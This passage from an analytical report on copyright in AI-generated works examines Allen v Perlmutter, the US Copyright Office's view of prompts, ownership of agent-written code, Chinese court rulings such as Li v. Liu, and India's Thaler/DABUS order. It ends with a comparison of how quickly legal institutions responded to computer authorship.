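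By contrast, the Copyright Office's Review Board refused in December 2023 to register a photograph that an AI program had repainted in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Board thought the applicant had too little control over the result, and officials later explained that the photograph was not clearly visible in it. An original work given to an AI system therefore has to remain recognisable in the output to support registration.

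A person can also hold copyright in the creative arrangement of AI material, as in *Zarya*, or in creative changes to it. Officials cited Midjourney's demonstration of its editing tool, in which the user generates a picture of a trail through a meadow, selects part of it, and asks for a stream there instead. They thought the result could qualify, depending on what the user did, because such a tool lets the user control and place individual elements. A film also keeps its copyright even if AI produced some of the special effects.

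The Office did not ask Congress for new legislation. Some people had argued that protection would encourage more works, while others feared that a flood of AI output would discourage human creators. The Office also considered arguments about creators with disabilities, foreign competition and legal certainty, and concluded that the case for extra protection "has not been made". In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, said that protecting expression determined by a machine would "undermine rather than further the constitutional goals of copyright".

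Unlike Perlmutter's reason, the finding about prompts depends on how capable the machines are, and officials wrote that they might reach a different conclusion if users gained more control. They also noted that progress could weaken the user's claim, for instance if systems rewrote more of users' prompts. In 1978, CONTU had combined a principle about authorship with a judgment about the computers of the time. The Office kept the two separate, so readers can see which conclusion new technology could overturn.

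### The wildlife photographer

Photography is the hardest comparison for the Office. A photographer who leaves a camera in a forest does not choose which animal walks past or how it stands. A person who prompts for a cat in a medium shot under soft light has chosen the subject, framing and type of lighting, and so may seem to have decided more than the photographer.

Officials answered that the photographer chooses the angle, location, exposure and speed, which determine how anything that passes the camera will look in the picture. When someone asks an AI system for "soft light", the system determines where the light falls. This distinction is convincing for a carefully placed camera, but less so for a phone snapshot, where software sets the focus and exposure and the person chooses only where to point the phone and when to press the button. The Supreme Court did not decide in 1884 whether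 ordinary photographs qualify for copyright. If a snapshot now qualifies because of those two quick choices, it seems strict to deny any copyright to a person who writes a page of instructions for an image.

A photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the picture. Government lawyers cited a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders in front of a church. The court held that the copyright did not extend to the pose, the clothes or the church against a blue sky. By analogy, Allen might own the framing of his image, if he could prove he chose it, but not the figures and the hall that Midjourney supplied.

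Allen also cited a law professor's research suggesting that Sarony had left the staging of his portraits and the operation of the camera to assistants. The U.S. Copyright Office replied, correctly, that the Supreme Court had not considered any such help, since the trial court had credited Sarony himself with the arrangements. But the reply doesn't address the apparent similarity between telling an assistant how to hang a curtain and writing a prompt. One possible difference is that a photographer can have a single fold moved and leave everything else as it is.

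### The six-hundredth revision

Allen could not do that. According to the government's lawyers, nothing in the record suggested that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. He could accept the whole image or reject it and try again. Officials had already described this in 2025 as "re-rolling" the dice and said that the effort involved was irrelevant.

An article in the National Law Review objects that many artists work in much the same way, adopting small accidents on the page or canvas. A publishers' association had told the Office that repeated prompting is no different from dabbing paint on a canvas until the picture matches the painter's vision. But each dab stays on the canvas, and the painter makes the next one in response. Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop would land, but he chose the colours and layers and applied the paint through his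 own movements.

The dice comparison is also imperfect. A player can't use earlier rolls to improve the next one, whereas Allen presumably changed his prompts after seeing what the previous ones produced. His last prompt was probably a much better description than his first, but it was still a description, and the system worked out the details.

Allen's remaining claim to authorship is his choice of one picture from about 2,500. His lawyers relied on Judge Frank's remark about adopting accidental variations. The Office reads Frank as discussing accidents in the copyist's own work, and that reading seems right, because the copyist was engraving the plate when the thunder made him jump. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, had told the Office that a customer who goes into a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, has not become a painter. Even Allen conceded that picking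 up a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner in the copyright sense.

The argument works less well for newer systems. In early 2025, around the time the Office published its conclusions, AI companies released image models that can edit an existing picture in response to plain English. A user who has generated a woodcut of a lighthouse can ask such a model to move the tower to the left, lower the waves and keep the rest. If the model makes these changes correctly, each instruction builds on the earlier ones. The user is still typing prompts, but can place individual elements, as the Office said Midjourney's editing tool allows people to do.

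It would be odd if her copyright depended on whether she selected the tower with a mouse or named it in a sentence. The better reading of the Office's position is that she can own whatever she actually determined, though its wording about repeated prompts suggests otherwise. In a January 2026 footnote, government lawyers said only that Allen's case did not concern the new models.

### Allen goes to court

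Allen sued in federal court in Colorado on 26 September 2024. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* records that he asked for judgment without a trial on 25 August 2025, and that Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting him nine days later. The Office asked for judgment in its own favour on 16 January 2026.

IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes Allen arguing that nobody could call his picture "garden variety", since it had won a state art competition. The Office replied that it had never called the picture uncreative. It objected that most of the creativity was not his. The prize does not answer that objection, because competition judges assess the picture and not who determined its details.

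The court does not appear to have ruled. *AI and Copyright* (Williamson, October 2026) still described the Office's position on prompts as under challenge. Perlmutter, the named defendant, is fighting her dismissal by the Trump administration. The Supreme Court has let her stay in office for now, according to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*.

Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* predicts that the case will address how much a human must contribute, which the appeals court left open in *Thaler*. But the judge could avoid that question by holding that Allen had to exclude the Midjourney image and refused. The Office says Allen's lawyers hardly responded to this point. The judge could also decide that officials reasonably found too little evidence of control because Allen had withheld his prompts. Even if Allen wins, the Office argues, the court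 can only tell it to reconsider the application, not to register the picture.

Other applicants have accepted the limits that Allen rejected. A year after the Office had counted hundreds of registered works with AI-generated material, its lawyers reported thousands of registrations for works "created using AI." These descriptions differ slightly, so the two figures do not reliably measure growth. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, and the count also omits applicants who did not disclose their use of AI. Still, the figures show that disclosing AI use does not usually prevent registration.

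### Software that people specify but do not write

The rules developed around pictures, but they may matter more for software. Guadamuz (2026) notes in *AI has no copyright?* that software companies rely on copyright for their licences, valuations and mergers. Open-source projects also rely on it to enforce the conditions under which anyone may use their code, such as sharing improvements.

Guadamuz collects estimates of how much code AI now writes. In early 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put it at 20 to 30 per cent of the code in the company's repositories. Google reported in 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's figure at about 80 per cent. One industry report estimates that AI writes around half of new code, and another study found that 92.6 per cent of developers use an AI coding assistant at least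 once a month.

These numbers measure different things. Microsoft's figure is for all the code it keeps, Google's is for new code, and the last counts developers, many of whom may get only occasional suggestions. The three companies also sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to advertise heavy use. Guadamuz acknowledges that precise figures are hard to get, and thinks even a quarter of new code would be a lot. Copyright depends on how much of the generated code people planned in detail or rewrote afterwards, which none of the estimates measure.

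The closest precedent is *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a 1989 appeal that the Office cites in both its 2025 conclusions and its brief against Allen. A woman had told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. She wrote no code and knew no programming language. The judges held that she was not an author, and compared supplying the idea for a program to supplying the disk.

Suppose that in 2026 a manager asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software with little supervision, for a payroll program. She lists what the program must do, and the agent writes forty files. She checks that the payslips are correct and puts the program on sale. She is in much the same position as the woman in the 1989 case, except that no human programmer can claim the code instead. Her employer cannot claim it as a work made for hire either, because under the reasoning in *Thaler*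 an employer's authorship comes from an employee who created something.

She probably owns the copyright in the text of her specification, if it is creative enough. That won't stop a competitor from copying the program, because the competitor has not copied her text. A longer specification would make no difference unless it settled how the code itself would be written.

An engineer has a much better claim if she designs the program's structure and writes the central routines, then asks the agent to translate them into another programming language. Her expression may be recognisable in the output, as Kashtanova's drawing is in *Rose Enigma*. She can also own whatever she rewrites, and perhaps the selection and arrangement of the forty files if she made those decisions. A competitor could then copy a routine the agent wrote by itself, but would risk infringement by copying the whole program.

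Engineers who supervise coding agents still do much of the choosing, rejecting and arranging that persuaded the Office to register programs in 1964. But the Office now says that choosing a single AI output is not creative in itself, so an engineer who only approves or rejects the agent's output may have no copyright in the result. An engineer who combines and reworks many outputs probably has copyright in some of the result.

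Even under the Copyright Office's rules, most large programs contain years of human-written code, which stays protected, as does the arrangement. Guadamuz therefore goes too far in writing that, on the prevalent view that AI output has no copyright, one of the world's most profitable industries is now in the public domain. Companies can also keep their source code secret, or run the program on their own servers and let customers use it only under contract. Open-source projects have fewer alternatives, because they publish their code and depend on copyright to bind strangers who copy it.

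Guadamuz suggests that much software may have no copyright, that the law may have to change, or that existing law may already contain the tools to deal with the problem. The Office's rules offer some support for the third possibility, but applying them to software would be laborious. A company that registers a program must disclose any AI-generated code beyond a trivial amount. If fifty engineers and several AI agents have revised the program every day for three years, it may be impossible to say who determined a particular line. Few companies will have reason to find out until they sue someone for copying and the defendant asks which parts a person wrote.

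## Courts in China and the copyright office in India reach different answers

In November 2023, judges in Beijing held that someone who had prompted an AI system for a portrait was the portrait's author. The US Copyright Office refuses such claims when the applicant has contributed only prompts. In August 2026, India's Registrar of Copyrights found that Stephen Thaler was legally the author of "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", the picture he had failed to register in the United States. His application in India still failed because he would not take the machine's name off the form.

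Outcomes other than the American one were therefore possible. Apart from one Indian registration that officials soon tried to withdraw, China and India share the American view that a machine cannot be an author. The countries differ over how much a person has to do to be an author.

### Film lawsuits and share prices

On 9 September 2018 the Beijing Film Law Firm (Feilin in Chinese) published a report on lawsuits in the city's film industry. It had 4,511 characters of text and 15 graphs. A copy without the firm's name appeared the next day on a publishing platform run by the search company Baidu. The firm sued, and Baidu argued that a Wolters Kluwer legal database had generated the report automatically.

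To check whether the database had produced the firm's text, the judges had the firm's lawyer run it in front of both sides, using keywords that Baidu chose. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *Civil Judgment*, the database's text had almost nothing in common with the firm's, so the firm had written its own text and owned the copyright. The graphs got no protection, because anyone who put the same data into the same software would get the same graphs. The firm said it had improved the lines and colours by hand but offered no proof.

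The judges also considered who would own a report that the database had produced by itself. They thought it could be original but would not be a "work", because no natural person (a human being) had created it. The developer had not chosen the keywords, and the user had only typed them in. The judges did not want strangers to copy such a report freely, so they thought the user should have some rights in it, though not authorship. They chose the user because the developer had already earned a fee and the user had more reason to publish the report. Samuelson had preferred the user on similar grounds in 1986. The judges left the content of these rights vague, and the case did not depend on them because the firm had written its own text. The firm won 1,560 yuan, about $227, according to Rouse's *News cases from China May 2019* (2019).

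*Tencent v. Yingxun* concerned a stock-market report that Tencent published on 20 August 2018, with a closing note that its program Dreamwriter had written it automatically. Dreamwriter had generated the report within two minutes of the market's close. Yingxun, which ran a website about loans, copied the report the same day, including the closing note.

According to China Justice Observer's *Chinese Court Backs Copyrights for AI-Created Works* (2020), the judges in Shenzhen accepted that no person had taken part during those two minutes, but they looked at what Tencent's staff had done earlier. The staff had chosen the data and its format, the conditions that triggered an article, the templates and the stock of language, and had trained the software that proofread the result. The judges treated this preparation as part of the creation, according to WIPO's summary of the case, and regarded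 the delay between the choices and the text as a normal feature of writing by software. They awarded Tencent 1,500 yuan.

CONTU required creative effort "at the time the work is produced". Tencent's article would have failed that test if the judges had applied it strictly. The judges' approach seems more sensible for a program its owner builds to write in a particular way, because the staff's choices affect the text regardless of when they make them.

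Lee (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Cases in China*, argues that the two rulings were quite similar because both protected text that people had produced with a program's help. The results were similar, but the reasoning is harder to reconcile. Both programs filled in templates with data, yet only the Shenzhen judges counted the choice of templates as authorship, possibly because Tencent's staff had prepared Dreamwriter for Tencent's own articles, whereas Wolters Kluwer had built a tool for outside users. The Shenzhen judges therefore never had to decide whether a programmer or an unrelated user was the author.

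### How Li made the portrait

On 24 February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a portrait of a woman at dusk. Li posted it online two days later with the label "AI illustration". On 2 March a blogger called Liu used the image, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem, and Li sued.

The Beijing Internet Court's judgment in *Li v. Liu* (2023) describes in unusual detail how Li made the image. Li downloaded a model tuned for Asian faces and a smaller add-on model, then typed two lists. The positive list included an ultra-photorealistic colour photo, an outdoor setting, a "japan idol", reddish-brown plaits, film grain and the light of the hour before sunset. The much longer negative list contained things to avoid, such as cartoons, badly drawn hands and watermarks.

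Li also chose the settings, including the number of steps the system takes to refine the picture, the picture's height, a guidance value that controls how closely the system follows the prompt, and the seed. Li then made three changes, keeping everything else the same each time.

| Picture | What Li entered or changed |
|---|---|
| First | Both lists; 33 steps, height 768, guidance 9, seed 2692150200 |
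| Second | Strength of the add-on model set to 0.75 |
| Third | Seed lowered by one, to 2692150199 |
| Fourth (published) | Words added to the positive list, including "shy", "coolpose" and "masterpiece" |

The judges accepted that the model had essentially drawn the lines and colours, but they credited Li with designing the woman and her presentation through the prompts, and the layout through the settings. They also credited the revisions, because Li had adjusted the instructions after seeing the early pictures and had chosen the picture that matched what Li wanted. In court, Li changed single words and settings and got different pictures. This persuaded the judges that the portrait was not a "mechanical" result that anyone would have obtained.

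That demonstration proves less than the judges thought. It shows that the picture depends on what the user enters, but a customer's order also affects what an artist paints, and that doesn't make the customer the author. Li had also reproduced the portrait for the court by entering the same words, settings and seed, just as two users with the same data would get the same graph in the Feilin case. A better argument for protecting the portrait is that Li had many more choices to make than the user in Feilin and made them for aesthetic reasons.

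The number of choices Li made is also easy to overstate. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* (2024) credits Li with selecting more than 150 prompts. But the judges found that Li wrote only the first group of negative prompts, eight terms such as "painting" and "cartoon", and copied the rest from an online forum. Copying the rest was a single choice. The judges did not mention the copying when they explained why the portrait was original.

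Li's revisions are stronger evidence. Li kept the seed fixed when changing the add-on model and again when adding the last words. Keeping the seed fixed tends to preserve a picture's general layout, so these changes could work as corrections to an existing picture. Changing the seed was closer to starting over with a new random picture. At least on the US government's account, all 624 of Allen's prompts started over in this way. The judges did not draw this distinction, but it would support their result better than the number of prompts does.

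### A commission with no artist

Like American officials, the Beijing judges compared the user to a customer who commissions a painting, but they reached the opposite conclusion. They agreed that the artist is normally the author when a customer gives the instructions. However, they wrote that an artist has a will of his own and adds his own judgment, while AI models at the present stage have no free will. Since the model could not be the author, they treated the user as a person creating with a tool.

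This rules out anyone other than the user as the author, but it doesn't show that the picture must have an author. For that, the judges relied on the purpose of copyright, which they took to be encouraging people to create, including with the newest tools. Liu's evidence gives some reason to doubt that people need the encouragement, since it included an online seller offering more than 12,000 AI pictures of women for 9.9 yuan, about $1.40.

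The developer of Stable Diffusion had no claim, because it made the tool but did not intend this picture, and its licence disclaimed rights in the output. Li had asked for 5,000 yuan and got 500, the legal minimum, plus a public apology. The judges added that people should clearly label pictures they make with AI, as Li had done.

### Courts ask for the records

Courts elsewhere in China at first took the same approach. In a ruling announced in March 2025, a court in Changshu gave copyright protection to a picture of half a heart on a city waterfront. The plaintiff had revised the prompts in Midjourney and, according to Schwegman's *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection*, edited the picture in Photoshop. The court awarded the plaintiff 10,000 yuan (Technology's Legal Edge, *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected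 by copyright*, 2025).

Less than two weeks after that announcement, on 19 March, a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a copyright claim to pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the judges wanted documents showing how the user had refined the prompts and adjusted the settings, and that the plaintiff could not supply enough. According to PYMNTS, the judges also noted that the plaintiff could not reproduce the pictures exactly, even with identical prompts.

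The Beijing Internet Court, which had decided in Li's favour, later rejected a copyright claim by a content creator named Zhou over a picture of a cat pendant. It announced the ruling on 16 September 2025, after a higher court had upheld it. Zhou had kept no record of the original process and tried to recreate the picture during the lawsuit. Li had also recreated a picture for the court, but by entering the original words and settings. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains that Zhou used the software's description function to work backwards from the finished image. One of the judges, Wang Yanjie, advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches, and records of what they selected and changed.

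In November 2025 a Shanghai court dismissed a copyright claim over six sets of Midjourney prompts, which the defendants had allegedly copied and used to make similar pictures. The judges found that the prompts were unordered lists without originality, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026).

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, describe these rulings as a "stricter approach", though they are stricter mainly about proof. None rejects the principle that a user can become an author through creative choices in prompts and settings. The plaintiff Li, who could show every step, would probably still win in Beijing. But a user who typed similar prompts and saved nothing would now probably lose, so the rulings narrow the earlier decision in practice.

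The Zhangjiagang ruling may reach further if other judges start to require that users be able to repeat a picture. That would be a mistake, because repeating the picture helps to prove the user's account, but control is a separate matter, as the US Copyright Office recognised. The Shanghai ruling is also in some tension with *Li v. Liu*, because Li's prompts were largely a list too. If such a list expresses nothing original, Li's authorship has to rest on the settings, the revisions and the final choice.

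Unlike American trial judges, who must follow their appeals courts, Chinese judges do not have to follow other courts' rulings. The Beijing Internet Court put *Li v. Liu* first in a list of model AI cases in 2025, the National Law Review reports. Such lists guide other judges but do not bind them. Chinese courts have continued to protect AI-assisted works. Rouse's *China Court Decision On AI Copyright Creation And Copying* (2026) describes a criminal case in Guangzhou in which judges sentenced two people for recording and reselling more than 1,700 short dramas made with AI.

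### India's clause and a painting called *Suryast*

Since 1994, section 2(d)(vi) of India's Copyright Act has defined the author of computer-generated writing, drama, music or art as "the person who causes the work to be created". Like Britain's section 9(3), it assigns ownership regardless of who created the expression. But "causes" is even less specific than "arrangements", and in ordinary speech could apply to what a programmer, a user or the program does.

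Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer, tested the Indian office with an AI painting app called RAGHAV, which an engineer had developed for him in 2019. Sahni gave it a photograph he had taken and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and it produced a picture called *Suryast*. He applied to register two AI-generated works. The Copyright Office refused the application that named RAGHAV as sole author, but in November 2020 it granted the one that named Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors, according to Managing IP's *India recognises AI as co-author of copyrighted artwork*.

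The Office does not seem to have explained why the app could be a co-author but not a sole author. On 25 November 2021, about a year after the registration, it sent Sahni a notice of withdrawal that asked about RAGHAV's legal status and pointed to section 2(d)(vi). Sahni replied on 8 December that the Act gave the Registrar no power to review or withdraw a registration, and that the only option was to ask a high court to correct the register. He told Managing IP that the notice did not rely on any provision for withdrawal. It is unclear whether the Office ever removed the entry. *Suryast* is also the repainted photograph that the US Review Board refused to register in December 2023.

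### Thaler wins the argument about originality

Thaler applied in India in the spring of 2022. He identified the machine as DABUS, another of his AI systems, rather than the Creativity Machine he had named in the United States. India's Copyright Office raised objections in July 2023 and scheduled a hearing for March 2024. Thaler's lawyer asked to postpone it by ten days, then heard nothing for two years.

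Thaler went to court to get a decision. The Delhi High Court's *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India & Anr* (2026), dated 9 April, records that the Office had issued a new hearing notice the day before. The judge asked the Registrar to finish the hearing within about eight weeks of its start. Thaler's counsel was named Ankit Sahni, apparently the same person who owns RAGHAV.

The Registrar, Unnat Pandit, rejected the application on 31 August 2026. The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026) first decides originality in Thaler's favour. Officials had objected in May that Indian law required creativity arising from human intellectual effort, but Pandit found the picture original enough because it did not copy any identified work, nobody had determined its composition in advance, and its arrangement of forms and colours was not trivial. He treated the author's identity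 as a separate question under section 2(d)(vi).

This approach looks for creativity in the picture and relies on the clause to identify the author, so it avoids the contradiction that Goold finds in British law, where a work with no human author must still show an author's creativity. But Pandit also said that the expression must originate from the author and show some skill and judgment. If DABUS determined the composition, it is not obvious whose skill and judgment the picture shows, and another official or a judge could reopen that point.

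On authorship, Thaler's lawyers argued that DABUS was the immediate cause of the picture and Thaler only an earlier one. Pandit answered that authorship under the clause depends on which person is responsible for the work's existence, and that a machine's last computational step does not settle this. Owning or designing the system would not be enough, because the person must have a connection to the particular work. Pandit found that connection in facts Thaler had supplied, which were that he had taken the photographs that went into the system, chosen the thesaurus entries and sentences, written descriptions linking words to pictures, configured DABUS, and started the process.

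Thaler had not given American officials that account of his contribution to the picture. It might not have satisfied them, since he still said the machine determined the final image, but it was enough under a clause whose only test is who caused the work.

Pandit offered to let Thaler name himself as author. Thaler refused unless the register also recognised DABUS as the generator, and Pandit would not accept the condition. He rejected the application because DABUS has no legal personality and cannot own a copyright or transfer it to Thaler. The headline of Thyagarajan's news report, *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, is a fair summary, although Pandit limited his findings to this application.

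The woman who asks an image generator for a woodcut of a lighthouse would have a reasonable case in India, because she started the process that led to the picture and the developer only built the system. But Pandit also spoke of "creative control" and material arrangements, and the woman did much less than Thaler, so her one-sentence request might not be enough.

### Quick answers and lasting ones

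Judges in Beijing decided the first Chinese dispute seven and a half months after the copying, and the first over an AI picture just under nine months after. Thaler waited about four years and five months for a reasoned decision in India, counting from the filing date he gave the High Court. The Office scheduled no hearing for two years of that time, so the delay was not due to the difficulty of the question.

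India's fastest decision, the RAGHAV registration, lasted about a year before officials tried to undo it. The Chinese rulings also came quickly, but their central requirement of human creative input has survived since 2019. Typing a few search terms did not meet it in the Feilin case, while a long description with several revisions did in *Li v. Liu*. The evidence that judges expected then changed within two years. The Chinese requirement probably lasted longer because judges had examined how the works were made and published their reasons, so later judges could adjust their demands without abandoning the rule. The RAGHAV registration came with no such reasoning.

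India had a statute early, but an answer took decades. The clause was 26 years old when the Office registered RAGHAV and 32 when Pandit explained what "causes" means. Few people had reason to ask before then. Pandit's order lets Thaler reapply with himself as the author, which would give him a strong claim to registration.

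## What the cases share, where they differ, and which claims about lag survive

India's copyright office first explained its 1994 clause on computer-generated works after 32 years, while judges in Beijing decided their first dispute over such a work in under eight months. The table below divides each delay into the same three intervals so that the cases can be compared fairly. The intervals are calculated from calendar years, so each figure can be off by almost a year. Two of the eight cases involve two institutions each and therefore take two rows.

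For institutions that took up the question before 2000, the lag runs from 1956, the year of "Push Button Bertha", the earliest computer-made work in any of the cases. For the others, it runs from the copying or the application that put the question before them.

| Case | Recognition lag | Decision lag | Revision lag | If another date is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office, early works | 1965 − 1956 = 9 | 1973 − 1965 = 8 | No change proposed after 2026 − 1973 = 53 | A written refusal of the song in 1956 would make recognition 0; Noll's account of 1965 would make the decision 0 |
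| CONTU | 1974 − 1956 = 18 | 1978 − 1974 = 4 | No change proposed after 2026 − 1978 = 48 | From the Copyright Office's 1965 reports, decision is 1978 − 1965 = 13 |
| OTA | 1986 − 1956 = 30 | No position taken | None | From Congress's request, recognition is 1986 − 1984 = 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1977 − 1956 = 21 | 1986 − 1977 = 9 | 1987 − 1986 = 1, to the bill; 2026 − 1988 = 38, to the repeal proposal | From the 1985 newspaper-grid ruling, recognition came 8 years early; counting the 2024 consultation as the proposal gives 36 |
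| WIPO and UNESCO | 1980 − 1956 = 24 | 1982 − 1980 = 2 | 1991 − 1982 = 9, to a staff proposal that governments turned down | Risset's 1979 article makes recognition 23 and decision 3 |
| Japan | 1973 − 1956 = 17 | 1973 − 1973 = 0 | No change proposed after 2026 − 1973 = 53 | Counting the detailed test of 1993 as the decision gives 20 |
| Thaler in the United States | 2019 − 2018 = 1 | 2025 − 2019 = 6, to the appeals ruling | None | The later application date makes recognition 0; the Office's own rule dated from 1973 |
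| US Copyright Office, generative AI | 2022 − 2022 = 0 | 2023 − 2022 = 1, to the guidance | None yet | Counting the full conclusions of 2025 gives 3 |
| China | 2019 − 2018 = 1 | 2019 − 2019 = 0 | None; courts asked for more proof after 2025 − 2023 = 2 | From the song, recognition is 2019 − 1956 = 63 |
| India | 1994 − 1956 = 38 | 1994 − 1994 = 0 | No change to the clause after 2026 − 1994 = 32 | Counting the 2026 order as the decision gives 32 |

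The recognition lags are the least reliable figures, because 1956 is an artificial starting date for most of these institutions. A love song broadcast on Los Angeles television that year gave Indian legislators no reason to act, and OTA did not exist until 1972. Using local starting dates changes the lags more than any other choice. In Britain it makes the lag negative, because Whitford's committee wrote about computer output before any known British dispute over it.

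The dates behind the decision lags are firmer. By the dates in the main columns, every institution that reached an answer did so within nine years of first writing about the question, and several did so in the same document. A dispute over cable television accounts for seven of the 13 years of delay from 1965 to 1978.

An answer can have a long revision lag whether or not it has been reconsidered. The US Copyright Office and Japan's advisers have each kept their basic answer for 53 years, and both revisited the question and gave reasons for keeping it. CONTU's answer has stood for 48 years, and Congress has never formally re-examined it.

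Marchant's theory implies that the Copyright Office should have become slower. The Office took up to eight years after 1965 to put a rule in writing, but issued guidance on generative AI six months after registering *Zarya of the Dawn*. The later officials had an advantage because they already had a rule to work from, but these dates still show little sign of the predicted slowdown.

### Does law always trail technology?

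Jason Allen's lawsuit is the best evidence that copyright law lags behind AI. In September 2022 he applied to register a picture made with a system that, according to the government, started afresh with every prompt. More than four years later, no court appears to have ruled, and newer models can revise an existing picture on request. When a judge decides, the ruling may be about a way of working that many users have given up.

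Britain passed a rule for works with no human author in 1988, 34 years before the public could generate AI pictures online. India passed its clause 28 years before that public access. So it is wrong to say that the law always lags, unless the claim means only that nobody acknowledges a problem before the first example of it exists. That is nearly true by definition and tells us little about institutions.

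The British rule came early, but it was flawed from the start or soon afterwards. Goold found a contradiction in section 9(3), which requires originality from a work with no author.

### Who had money at stake

A more careful claim is that institutions act when many people are affected and money is at stake, rather than when someone first sees the problem. The Copyright Office's recent work fits this well. Once millions of people could generate pictures, it issued guidance, opened a public inquiry and published its conclusions in under two and a half years.

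The same Office supplies the counterexample, since in 1965 its examiners described the problem accurately from a handful of works. The U.S. Copyright Office also observed, about computer programs, that an industry takes time to learn that protection is available and to claim it routinely. A small number of applications may therefore mean only that many potential applicants don't yet know about protection or routinely claim it.

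The claim holds better for legislatures than for officials. Congress enacted CONTU's software proposals in 28 months, and Japan's legislature passed its exception for training data 14 months after an expert panel recommended moving ahead. Industries wanted both laws. Hardly anyone asked for a rule on who owned a tune composed by a computer, and neither legislature passed one.

Britain's 1988 bill had commercial backing even though few firms had computer-generated works to protect, because firms that expected to have them lobbied for it. That commercial interest had faded by 2024, when ministers asked whether to remove the protection and most AI companies had little to say.

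Section 9(3) has been an exception to Collingridge's dilemma of control, which predicts that by the time officials understand a technology, too much depends on it for them to change course. Hardly anyone had relied on the rule, so ministers could propose removing it without major opposition.

### One word or a special clause

US copyright law has relied on the word "author" since before computers existed. Judges and officials have applied it to a studio portrait, a plotter drawing and a Midjourney picture without asking Congress to change it. This is good evidence that a broad standard can adapt.

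Courts cannot carry out every policy by interpreting the word "author," though. A judge who applies the word to an automatic weather map can find that somebody created the map or that nobody did, but cannot give the copyright to the forecasting company simply because it paid for the map. A legislature that wants that result has to say so in a statute, as Parliament tried to do.

Countries can also adapt the same broad standard in different ways without passing a new law. Judges in Beijing and officials in Washington both require a human creative contribution, but they disagree about whether prompts can supply it. As a result, an artist may own the copyright in a picture in one country but not in the other.

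Section 9(3) is the obvious example of early legislation that aged badly. India's clause, written only six years later, is the best counterexample. In 2026 the Registrar, Unnat Pandit, could apply its test to a machine the drafters had never seen, although another official or a judge may reject his reading of originality.

Other legislatures' interest in the British rule is weaker evidence in its favour. *Artificial Authors* (2024) notes that several jurisdictions have replicated the rule and that commentators in the United States and Australia have shown interest in following it. But India and Ireland adopted their versions before a British judge first interpreted the original in 2006, so they copied an untested rule.

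Even the software amendments of 1980 soon showed a gap. They allow the owner of a program to copy it as an "essential step" in using it. CONTU and the courts took this to cover only the copying a computer does when it loads the program. By 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment was warning that a programmer who copied a program to study how it worked might be infringing. The amendments still served their main purpose. Early statutes seem to become outdated where their drafters had to guess, and a narrow statute may require only a few guesses.

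On this evidence, *Law Proofing the Future* is correct that special legislation is risky, but Britain's did little harm because the right it created went unused.

### How foresight failed

The last common claim is that experts see what is coming but misjudge when. British ministers did this in June 2022, when they kept section 9(3) partly because they thought AI was at too early a stage to judge. Within six months the public was using AI to generate pictures and essays online.

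OTA is the counterexample. In 1986 it advised Congress that the question could wait, which was more or less true for decades. It also predicted that the question would need an answer once interactive computing became cheap. Congress made no use of this forecast, even though its timing was good.

More of the failures came from misunderstanding the machine than from acting at the wrong time. CONTU believed that a computer could do "only what it is directed to do", although programs had been choosing musical notes since 1956. In 1991, WIPO's staff set aside research on perception and natural language as less relevant to copyright. The 1965 examiners asked whether a person or a machine had created a work, but not which person counted as the author if one wrote the program and another ran it.

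OTA avoided most of this because its analysts had read recent work in artificial intelligence. They knew of programs that compared their rules with what they encountered, generalised, and rewrote the rules. This led them to ask whether the owner of a program also owns its output, and whether the answer changes if the programmer could not have foreseen that output or the user supplied the data. They also asked about works made mostly by the machine, "presuming that authorship in outputs might be measured", and the Copyright Office was still working on how to measure it in 2025.

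British ministers made a different mistake, about cost. Lord Young expected that investors would not pay for AI systems without legal protection. That is plausible when a work is expensive to make and cheap to copy, but by the time of *Li v. Liu*, a Chinese seller was offering AI pictures for less than a thousandth of a yuan each. At that price, copying saves a buyer almost nothing, and the maker has almost no investment to recover.

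Nobody had the job of monitoring computer authorship, and this was the easiest failure to avoid. CONTU asked Congress and the Copyright Office to monitor the subject continuously but set no date for a report. OTA closed in 1995. After rejecting its staff's proposal, WIPO did not open another discussion of AI for almost 28 years. These bodies could have scheduled reviews without predicting anything, and Congress had already required one every five years for library photocopying.

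The mistaken view of the machine probably harmed the reasoning more than any error of timing did, and nobody had to correct that view because no review was scheduled.

### Grimmelmann's argument that nothing is new

There may have been less to foresee than all this suggests. Grimmelmann (2016) argues in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* that computers raise no special problem of authorship. He considers five ways in which computer-generated works might differ from others and rejects each.

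He calls the first two straw men. The first is that computer output is digital, but digitising a painting doesn't change who painted it. The second is that people make the output with computers. In response, he imagines an artist drawing with a pen while a second artist repeats each of her movements on a tablet. Both make the same creative choices and end up with the same picture, so it would be strange if only one were an author.

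Grimmelmann also considers the fact that programs follow explicit rules. He replies that a creator can be creative in choosing the rules, just as she can in choosing among the results they allow. He adds that drawing software records every step so that the user can undo it. That record is itself a program for redrawing the picture, so every drawing could be expressed as a set of instructions.

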